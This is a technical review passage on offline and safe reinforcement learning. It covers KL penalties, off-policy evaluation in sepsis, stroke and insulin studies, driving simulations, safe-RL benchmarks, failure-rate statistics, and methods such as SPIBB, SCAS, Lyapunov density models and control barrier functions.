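
On the same five environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the original and remained competitive on the true reward. The improvement in worst-case returns is largely expected, since the method trains for that measure. The worst-case scores also leave out runs that reached state-action pairs the reference never visited, because the worst case there has no lower limit. In the pandemic and insulin environments, the discriminator found no such pairs, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

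A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars. This rules out implausible rewards and shows which feature a policy is most vulnerable to. The version's advantage shrank when the true reward used features absent in training. Both versions need a value for r. Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, but the chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

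### When pessimistic training survives a wrong reward

The experiments with hackable rewards let the policy explore, so it could find the hack. Offline learning can behave very differently. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, in a grid where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava, a pessimistic offline method learned the same good behaviour from three different wrong rewards.

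The algorithm and a pattern in the data together explain this result. The algorithm starts from the lowest possible values and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action that occurs n times in a given state. In the log, attempts that touch the lava end early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The algorithm treats an attempt that ends early as if it had earned the lowest possible return. It therefore favours behaviour that keeps the agent inside the data for the whole episode, which in this log is also the behaviour the designers want.

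A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. An episode lasts 100 steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the learner assumes −1 for every step without data. A wrong reward gives +1 for each step towards the lava and 0 for everything else. If attempts that end in lava last 10 steps, they are worth 10 − 90 = −80, while staying at the key is worth 0, so the learner avoids the lava even though the reward favours approaching it. If those attempts last 60 steps, they are worth 60 − 40 = 20 and the protection fails.

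The effect therefore depends on bad behaviour leaving shorter records than good behaviour. This may be true of driving logs if recording stops after a crash, but it isn't true when the bad behaviour is safe but useless, such as circling a car park for an hour. In medical logs, good treatment could even leave the shorter records if patients who recover leave hospital early and their records stop, unless the designers treat recovery as a continuing state.

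This is evidence that a wrong reward does not always produce bad behaviour, but the protection comes from how people collected the data. The penalty on unfamiliar actions helps because it makes the learner favour long trajectories that the data cover well. Good results from an offline method are therefore weak evidence that its reward was right, since a different reward might have produced the same policy.

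### KL penalties in current language-model training

For language models, a KL penalty on the model's outputs is still the usual baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as the industry standard, and Liu and colleagues (2026) still present their method as an alternative to existing penalties. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the penalty's success to the reference already being a capable model, which training on the reward only has to refine. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the penalty alone explains why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well.

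These papers compare methods rather than survey commercial systems, so they can't show how many developers still used the penalty in 2026, or how strongly they applied it. Developers can compute the penalty from the two models' output probabilities without a discriminator, which is its main practical appeal. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice of distance to matter more as developers train models over long conversations and with tools, because action and occupancy penalties may start to differ.

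## What has been found in medicine, driving and robotics?

Hospitals cannot test a half-trained policy on patients, so researchers usually evaluate medical policies on past records. Driving researchers can use a simulator, and robotics groups can sometimes test on the robot itself. Each kind of test misses different things, and these gaps matter most for rare, severe failures.

### Judging a policy on past records

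Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from decisions made under a different policy. Its basic form, importance sampling, weights each patient by the probability of their treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy.

Suppose doctors gave a low dose to 90 of 100 similar patients, and 72 survived. They gave the other ten a high dose, and nine survived. A new policy would choose the high dose half the time, so each high-dose patient has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each low-dose patient has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The new policy's estimated survival rate is (9 × 5 + 72 × 0.56)/100, or 85%, compared with 81% under the doctors. If one more high-dose patient had died, both figures would be 80%.

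The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. It is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 36 patients in this example and 10 for a policy that always chooses the high dose. This is roughly n/(1 + χ²), where n is the number of patients and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's treatment sequences and the doctors'. Keeping that divergence small therefore makes a policy easier to test, whether or not it improves training.

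When a patient receives several treatments, the patient's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. If the new policy recommends exactly one action in each state, a patient has a nonzero weight only if the doctors took the recommended action every time. The table applies this to 3,855 patients with 13 decisions each, the test-set size and average stay in a sepsis dataset described below.

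| How often doctors choose the recommended action | Chance that all 13 decisions match | Matching patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 980 |
| 80% | 5.5% | 212 |
| 70% | 1.0% | 37 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The estimate is therefore weakest for the policies that differ most from the doctors' decisions, which are also the ones that most need testing. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, discusses the alternative of running the policy in a learned simulation of the patient. This avoids the weights but requires an accurate simulation. Another alternative, fitted Q-evaluation, learns the finished policy's Q-values from the log. It can use every patient, but it must extrapolate for actions the doctors did not take.

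### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but disagree about the doses. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned a dosing policy from past records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the developers used 17,083 intensive-care patients, split each stay into four-hour blocks, and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Survival was highest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones, according to a summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*.

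Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how such results can mislead. They trained their own policy on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same hospital database. The policy chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and its reward depended only on survival. When they plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But they got almost the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so agreement with almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses looks beneficial.

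Importance sampling relied on a small, unrepresentative group of patients. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the learned policy's recommended treatment throughout. They stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. One weighted estimator ranked "never treat" above every other policy because the patients who matched it had been well enough to go without treatment.

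The learned policy also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the log had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while the log had no data on similar patients left untreated. The algorithm therefore assigned a higher value to the untried option, an example of the extrapolation error described earlier. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to stay close to what physicians do, partly because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried".

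### Newer sepsis studies

The largest recent sepsis result also comes from past records. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers trained a rule on 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of these patients, while the rule recommended it for 87%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

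Unlike earlier studies, this one used several external datasets and ran two checks for spurious associations, which found none. But the rule's recommendations differ widely from what doctors did. At least 5,698 of the 8,884 patients for whom it recommended vasopressin never received the drug. Of those who did, only 14% started in the recommended hour.

The association with mortality also depended on modelling choices. It was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour blocks, or weighted each part of the reward equally. An unrecorded factor could explain the entire association if it had a risk ratio of about 1.46 with both agreement and mortality. A doctor's impression at the bedside could plausibly be such a factor. The study supports running a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin but is not strong enough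 to justify changing treatment.

Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, used a KL penalty directly. Three off-policy estimators all scored their policy above the clinicians on held-out records:

| Estimator | Clinicians | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 8.60 | 9.18 | 0.58 |
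| Fitted Q-evaluation | 17.76 | 18.42 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, which combines weights with a model | 17.50 | 17.80 | 0.30 |

The agreement is only partly reassuring. Unless the estimators use different scales, two of them differ by about 9 points on the value of the clinicians' own policy, roughly 14 times the largest gain. The selected penalty weight was also only 0.0005. Under the standard objective, a policy that diverged from the clinicians' policy by 100 nats would then lose only 0.05 points, so the penalty would do little to keep it near the data.

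In sepsis, even a perfect model of doctors' decisions can be a poor reference policy. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors stop vasopressors both when patients recover and when dying patients move to comfort care, and that the records don't label which reason applied. A policy that stays close to the doctors' decisions could therefore learn to withdraw vasopressors from patients who still need them. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, add that outcomes in these records partly reflect earlier decisions about whom to keep treating, since stopping treatment can make a pessimistic prognosis come true.

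No completed trial of a learned sepsis-treatment policy appears to exist. *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, a trial-registry entry, describes an observational study of the AI Clinician with an estimated 15 patients. More broadly, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, a review of randomised trials, that most research in the field develops models without testing them prospectively.

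### When the reward measures how ill the patient was

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how a medical policy can appear to outperform doctors because of a flaw in the reward. The study used records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea and six treatment options, mainly drugs that prevent blood clots. Each patient had only two decision points, yet the effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

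The standard reward depended mainly on disability after three months. But a patient's condition on arrival explained about 70% of the variation in that outcome, so the reward largely measured how ill the patient had been. Rhee trained a model to predict disability from information available before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. A severely ill patient who does slightly better than expected then counts as a success, while a mildly ill patient who recovers as expected adds nothing to the reward.

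| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Standard, with final disability corrected for prognosis | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| With the penalty, both parts corrected | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

One step on the seven-point disability scale changes the reward by about 0.17, so the largest gain is only about 0.06 steps. The correction removed three-quarters of that gain. Some of what it removed could be real benefit, because the correction can also absorb part of a treatment's effect, but Rhee puts this share at no more than 27%. When the outcome was disability after one year, the estimated gain also fell, from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

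In an initial comparison, Rhee tested CQL, BCQ, IQL, behaviour cloning and a method that treats decisions as sequence prediction. None gave convincing evidence of improvement over the doctors. Reading the policy's value directly from the Q-network used in training gave estimated gains 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. This would be expected if the policy had picked actions whose values the network overestimated.

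Keeping the learned policy close to the doctors' treatment choices cannot correct a reward like this one, because the error is already in the outcomes of the treatments they gave. Rhee treats the correction as a stress test rather than as proof of the drugs' effects. The results come from one national registry, but they give good reason to doubt small gains in other clinical studies that use uncorrected outcomes.

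### Insulin: from records to a randomised trial

Insulin dosing offers faster feedback than sepsis treatment, since nurses can measure glucose several times a day. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports an offline policy trained on the records of 5,228 patients. The policy's estimated reward exceeded the clinicians' by 1.29 points on internal test records and by 0.39 on records from other sources. Clinicians who reviewed its recommendations rated it as comparable to senior colleagues or better, but it was not used to dose any patients.

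Other researchers have tested a learned insulin-dosing policy on hospital wards. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a policy trained by interacting with a model of patients. In a feasibility trial with 16 patients and no control group, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. Hospital care can lower glucose by itself, so this result provides little evidence about whether the policy outperformed doctors.

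Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, using what appears to be the same system. They randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China to receive insulin doses either recommended by the system or chosen by senior physicians. Over five days, patients in the system's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the physicians' group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The lower end was above the preset limit of −6 points, so the system met the trial's definition of "not inferior".

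This is the strongest clinical evidence here because patients received the recommended doses. But physicians reviewed every recommendation and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the system only under supervision. The trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, acute complications of diabetes, or severe infections, which largely removed the states most likely to be unfamiliar or dangerous.

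### Predicting human driving and actually driving

Researchers can score a driving policy by comparing its next action with the human's in each recorded state. Errors never accumulate in this test because each prediction starts from the human's position. They can accumulate in a simulator, where the policy continues from wherever its own steering took it.

The two tests can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy puts the car 1 cm too far left at every step, while another puts it 3 cm off in a random direction each time. The first policy has a third of the second's error on the log. But after 150 steps without corrections (ten seconds at 15 decisions per second), the first is 1.5 metres off course, while the second is typically off by about 37 cm.

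*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared imitation with imitation plus reinforcement learning, using over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. The combined objective is the return plus a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the human's logged actions. The return comes from practice in a simulator, with penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The return is the policy's only guide in states far from the logged driving.

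The simulator replayed ten-second scenes, with all other road users moving as recorded. A separate model ranked scenes by the likelihood of a collision or near miss. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the vehicle collided or left the road, for policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes.

| Method | Hardest 1% of scenes | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance covered, % of human's |
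|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98 |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71 |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88 |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all scenes it had no advantage, and it covered less distance, which may have helped it avoid some collisions. These results are consistent with the view that imitation is adequate where demonstrations are plentiful and that the reward matters more where they are scarce.

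Replayed traffic affects the results in ways that are hard to correct. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of the better imitator. In 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of the imitator's, another road user ran into the car because it was no longer where the human driver had been. Real drivers would often have braked, so the simulator probably exaggerated the combined method's failures. It could also miss crashes in which another driver reacts badly to an unusual manoeuvre.

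The more recent self-play experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, described earlier, support the same conclusion, since the trained policies succeeded far more often than the cloned policies used as their references. Both projects relied on extensive simulator training, so their success does not show that a fixed log would have been enough.

The absolute failure rates are still high by the standards of real traffic. A rate of 2.81% per ten-second scene is equivalent to about one failure every six minutes. These figures can be used to compare methods under the same conditions, but they are not estimates of how often a deployed car would crash.

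### Adding a limit on cost

A reference policy can encourage safe behaviour only indirectly, by imitating somebody who was careful. Offline safe reinforcement learning records safety separately. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, such as 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The task is to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

where d is the largest acceptable expected cost. A common method maximises reward minus λ times cost, raising λ while the estimated cost is above d and lowering it when there is room to spare. Many methods also restrict the policy's distance from the logged behaviour.

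The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still have an occasional disastrous episode. If 99 episodes have a cost of 5 each and one has a cost of 400, the average is 8.95, which satisfies a limit of 10. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection and proposes modelling the extreme outcomes directly.

An offline learner also has to estimate costs from the log. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that data from high-stakes settings contain few violations or none. If the logged drivers never crashed, every logged cost is zero, and a network can fit the data perfectly while predicting zero cost for a crash. The learner may also miss states that look safe but lead to a violation later. Cost estimates, like Q-values, are therefore unreliable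 for actions missing from the log.

### What the safety benchmarks show

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) set out to provide offline datasets with explicit safety constraints, which earlier datasets lacked. The tasks run in simulators, and researchers commonly scale the costs so that the limit is 1. The table gives scaled reward and cost for four methods on some of the car tasks, as reported by *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces the method SDGD.

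| Task | CPQ (reward / cost) | CCAC (reward / cost) | CAPS (reward / cost) | SDGD (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons | 0.22 / 40.06 | 0.47 / 33.25 | −0.02 / 0.73 | −0.04 / 0.63 |
| Driving in circles | 0.22 / 17.40 | −0.46 / 4.00 | 0.51 / 5.97 | 0.14 / 0.84 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.10 / 6.31 | 0.94 / 16.97 | 0.10 / 2.14 | 0.07 / 0.98 |
| Pushing a box | −0.03 / 10.00 | −0.07 / 19.62 | 0.10 / 1.89 | 0.04 / 0.70 |

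Some methods trained to respect the limit still exceed it many times over. Across the full set of tasks, each of the eight methods compared stayed within the limit on between 2 and 36 tasks. SDGD did so on the most tasks, but it earned little reward on these car tasks. Its average cost in the goal task was just below the limit, so "safe" here means that the average number of violations is acceptable, not that there are none.

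The scores also depend on the test's settings. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) found that their method, CAPS, was safe on 34 of 38 tasks. In the 2026 comparison it was safe on 21. Stricter cost limits could explain much of the difference, but a designer choosing a method for a real machine could not predict from either number how the method would behave under other conditions.

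### SEVPO and tests on robots

In *Divide and Conquer*, Zhu, Ying and Wei argue that offline safe methods fail partly because they update the policy the same way in every state. Their method, SEVPO (selective value learning and policy optimisation), learns deliberately cautious cost estimates and uses them to separate safe from unsafe states. In safe states, it seeks reward within the cost limit and regularises the policy selectively, while in unsafe states it ignores reward and searches for the lowest-cost escape route.

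Suppose a car has drifted onto the shoulder. Steering back has an expected reward of 1 and an expected cost of 1, while accelerating along the shoulder has an expected reward of 20 and an expected cost of 8. If the cost weight λ is 2 in every state, steering back scores 1 − 2 = −1 and accelerating scores 20 − 16 = 4, so the policy accelerates. A rule that minimises cost in unsafe states would steer back. A higher λ would also prevent the acceleration, but it could make the policy too cautious when the car is in its lane.

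Zhu and colleagues report better results than earlier offline safe methods on datasets of varying quality. They also used only offline data to train a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, for changing environments. The robot test makes the approach more credible than simulated scores alone would, but it cannot establish that falls or collisions are rare. The approach also depends on classifying states correctly. A cautious cost estimate reduces the risk of treating a dangerous state as safe, but it still has to extrapolate to states that are not in the training data.

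Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) doubt that offline data are enough for unfamiliar scenes, and in *FOSP* they continue training vision-based robots online after the offline stage. Their concern is consistent with the robot-arm disturbance tests described earlier, in which imitation policies that scored well under normal conditions often failed after modest changes.

*SEVI* (2026) reports results from real robots that learned by practising. A recovery policy took over when the task policy proposed an action that looked unsafe. Compared with SQRL, an earlier safe-learning method, this reduced unsafe events during training by 57% when inserting a USB plug, 30% when removing blocks and 13% when moving a nut. The final success rate on the USB task was 84%, compared with 69% for SQRL. The robots still had unsafe events while learning, which is acceptable when inserting a USB plug but would not be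 when dosing a patient's insulin.

### How many safe trials are enough?

When a test ends without an incident, the true failure rate may still be well above zero. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

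| Failure rate to rule out | Incident-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half, to about 4,740 for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

In the randomised insulin trial, none of the 75 patients in the system's group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose). This result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.9% per five-day treatment. For the 16-patient feasibility trial, the limit is 17%. If the system caused severe hypoglycaemia in one patient in 1,000, a group of 75 would have a 93% chance of showing no cases. Such trials can compare average glucose control and detect common harms but are far too small to detect rare ones.

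Past records contain many more patients, but the relevant number is the effective sample size. With no failures among 25 matching patients, the true failure rate could still be 11%. This calculation is also optimistic, because the matching patients in the sepsis data had unusually short stays. If doctors never gave a treatment, there are no matching patients, so the records cannot directly show its dangers, however many patients they include.

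A simulator can run three million trials at little expense and is well suited to finding failures and comparing policies in scenes too dangerous to stage. However, trials without failures only put a limit on the failure rate inside the simulator. If black ice causes one crash in 10,000 real trips and the simulator has no ice, more runs will not reveal those crashes.

Testing in real operation can reveal such causes if the trials cover the conditions in which they occur, but it is slow. At 20 minutes per trial, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,000 hours without an incident. Retraining the policy restarts the count, unless the testers can justify assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

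## What can a policy do once it has left its data?

A penalty on actions can make unfamiliar states less common, but it cannot rule them out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which a trained policy can reach them. The policy may take an action outside the data. The environment may be random, so that even a logged action in a logged state can lead to an unfamiliar one. An outside force, such as a gust of wind or a person's push, may also move the machine. Most offline methods leave the policy's behaviour in unfamiliar states to extrapolation.

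### Falling back on the existing policy

Many organisations already have a working policy, called the baseline, and want a new one that is at least as good. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a rule for this, known as SPIBB. If the log contains fewer than N examples of an action in a given state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. A relaxed version may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it.

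Suppose the log contains 200 decisions made behind a slow lorry, and N is 10. Three of those decisions were swerves that happened to end well, so the estimated value of swerving is far too high.

| Action | Count | Estimated Q-value | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB | KL penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 120 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Change lane | 72 | 1.5 | 35% | 95% | 98% | 0.9% |
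| Brake hard | 5 | 0.2 | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Swerve onto the shoulder | 3 | 9.0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98% |

SPIBB keeps the probability of swerving at 2% however high the estimated value of swerving, while the KL-penalised policy swerves almost every time. The relaxed version of SPIBB gives up hard braking on the evidence of five examples. If those five turned out badly by chance, the car can no longer brake hard in an emergency. Laroche and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the strict version, although the relaxed one usually did better in their experiments.

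The guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the baseline's by at most

4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) )

minus the improvement that the learner estimates from the log. Here V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The designer chooses N, so a higher threshold gives more safety and more copying. The numbers are discouraging, though. For a 25-state grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest return of 1, a threshold of 10 gives a limit of about 180 at 95% confidence. Bringing the limit down to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of each action in each state.

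The evidence for practical thresholds is therefore experimental. In a grid of that size, where the baseline earned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6, Laroche and colleagues repeated the training 100,000 times on fresh datasets. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the logs held only one or two examples of them. The worst 1% of SPIBB runs averaged at or above the baseline, except for slight losses when the threshold was low and the log had only ten episodes. When the baseline was close to random, however, SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets and ordinary learning did better.

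If nobody has tested the baseline in an unfamiliar state, falling back on it offers little protection. In a skid that the log never recorded, every count is zero and SPIBB copies the baseline completely. This is useful if the baseline is a controller that engineers have tested on skid pans, but if it is a clone of a driver, its response to the skid is an extrapolation, which the new policy inherits. The theorem still holds if the car crashes, because it guarantees only that the new policy performs about as well as the baseline, which would have crashed too. The pessimistic imitator instead queries a live person for help.

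The theory also assumes that the baseline collected the log. When Laroche and colleagues collected it with a random policy instead, SPIBB still outperformed its competitors, but it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the log had 20 episodes or fewer.

### Steering back towards the data

Mao and colleagues train the policy to recover. Their method, SCAS, first learns a model of the dynamics from the log, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Training then repeats four steps:

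1. Take a logged state s and the state s′ that followed it.
2. Add a little random noise to s, which gives a nearby state ŝ that may lie outside the log.
3. Use the model to predict where the policy's action in ŝ would lead.
4. Adjust the policy to bring that prediction closer to s′.

If the noise puts a car slightly nearer the kerb than the driver ever was, the policy learns to steer back to the line the driver took next. DAgger gets such corrections from the demonstrator, while SCAS gets them from the learned model. SCAS weights each example by exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))), where V is the estimated value of a state. With α = 5, a logged step that raised the value by 0.2 gets a weight of 2.7, and one that lowered it by 0.2 gets 0.37. Earlier correction methods lacked this weighting and could steer the policy back to familiar but bad states.

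The same term discourages unlogged actions. Without the noise, and with deterministic dynamics, its optimum is the usual exponential formula, with the behaviour policy as the reference and αV(next state) in place of Q/β. An action the demonstrator never took therefore keeps a probability of zero. The proof covers only logged states, so it does not guarantee that the policy will recover from other states.

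Mao and colleagues tested recovery directly in a maze measuring 3 by 5 units. They deleted every logged step that touched a 1.5 by 2.5 unit rectangle in one corner, then started the trained policies at random points inside that rectangle.

| Method | Steps to leave the deleted area | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 37.7 ± 6.7 | 335.0 ± 114.9 |
| SCAS | 22.8 ± 3.1 | 571.9 ± 2.7 |

SCAS also lost less performance than three other methods when random disturbances altered the policy's actions in simulated locomotion tasks. On the standard versions of those tasks, it had the highest total score of the nine methods in the main comparison, using the same settings throughout.

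The training noise had a standard deviation of only 0.003, mostly on states rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The deleted rectangle was hundreds of times wider than that, so the policy must have generalised far beyond the states it was trained on. Generalising is easy for a point that can move in any direction across a flat map, but it would be much harder for a car at the limit of its tyres' grip, where turning towards the road can make a skid worse. Adding more noise would not solve this, because a standard deviation of 1 sharply reduced performance.

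SCAS also depends on its dynamics model, which learns only from logged data. A model trained on dry asphalt predicts that the usual turn of the wheel will bring the car back, even on ice. Mao and colleagues found that returns rose with the model's accuracy, but they measured it on logged data. So far, SCAS mainly handles continuous actions, such as steering angles.

*RAD* (2025) retrieves promising states from the log while the policy is running and uses them as the policy's targets. It outperformed the baselines when tests started from states in a different dataset.

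### Staying where a way back exists

A policy cannot recover from some states, so it has to avoid them in advance. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimating how densely the log covers each state and action, and forbidding those below a limit, can fail because this checks only the present step. Suppose a car can take either of two forest roads, and the lowest permitted density is 0.05.

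| Road | Density now | One step later | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The limit permits both roads at first. A car that goes left soon has no permitted action at all.

A Lyapunov density model instead scores each action by the rarest point on the best route that follows it:

G(s, a) = min over future actions of ( max over time of −log P(sₜ, aₜ) )

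where P is the density of the log. The left road scores 9.2 and the right road 2.3. Since −log 0.05 is 3.0, the limit now excludes the left road. The learner can estimate G much as it estimates Q-values, by repeatedly setting G(s, a) to the larger of −log P(s, a) and the lowest G available in the next state. Q-learning adds up rewards along the route, whereas here a single rare state is enough to disqualify it.

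If G is exact and the dynamics are deterministic, the guarantee holds because every permitted action leads to a state with another action whose G is no higher, and G is never below −log P. A controller that starts within the limit can therefore stay within it forever. A plain density limit does not give this guarantee, even if the controller plans further ahead. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case where the trap lies one step beyond it, and the plain limit fails even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data.

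A learned G is less reliable. The error bounds include errors in both the density estimate and the fit of G, and discounting weakens the guarantee over time. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01, the density guaranteed 100 steps ahead is only about 0.000003, even with no other errors. Learning without a discount avoids this decay for systems that eventually settle.

Kang and colleagues used the model to restrict a planner in three simulated tasks: a hopping robot, a lunar lander and glucose control. This worked better than a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement between several dynamics models, or no limit. The results depended heavily on the threshold. With a loose threshold the hopping robot fell over, and with a strict one it stood still, a behaviour well covered by the data but useless for the task. Laroche and colleagues saw the same failure in a competing method, which learned to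 stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.

The log must also contain actions that keep the system in states the data covers well. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards unless controlled. With data from small random actions, a controller could remain at high density only in a tiny region, whereas with data from a stabilising controller it could do so in most of the well-covered area. The method's guarantee applies only from within the permitted region, so it offers little once a gust of wind has pushed the system outside.

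### Filtering actions with a known safety limit

A control barrier function takes its limits from a designer instead of the log. The designer writes a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a walking robot, h might be the clearance to the nearest obstacle. If the robot controls its velocity v directly, a filter then requires

∇h · v ≥ −αh

where ∇h is the direction in which clearance grows fastest and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach the obstacle no faster than α times the remaining clearance. With α = 1 per second, that means at most 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and 0.5 from half a metre. The permitted speed reaches zero at the boundary, so a robot that obeys the rule never crosses it. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second with half a metre to spare, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves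 any sideways movement unchanged.

This requires a correct h and a model of how commands change the robot's position, but the state need not resemble the log. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used simplified models for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. For avoiding obstacles, it treated the robot as a disc moving across the floor, and for climbing stairs, it tracked the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser.

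The filter was used only during training in simulation and removed before the robot ran, because noisy position estimates and limited onboard computing make a filter hard to run on a humanoid. It corrected unsafe actions, and an extra reward term penalised the policy for needing the correction. The table shows success rates in a simple navigation task over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on at run time | Filter off at run time |
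|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter but without the safety reward had come to depend on the filter, and did worse once it was removed than a policy trained with no protection. Adding the reward largely fixed this, but the failure rate still rose from 1% to 7.3% when the filter was removed. Most of the benefit that remains without the filter seems to come from the reward, since training with the reward alone gave almost the same result.

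On the real robot, the policy avoided obstacles even when an operator's command pointed straight at them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high that a policy trained without the barrier terms could not climb. These were demonstrations, without a measured failure rate. *HULK* (2026), which uses the same technique for humanoids that push and carry things, states that the mathematical guarantee does not carry over to the policy when it is deployed without a filter.

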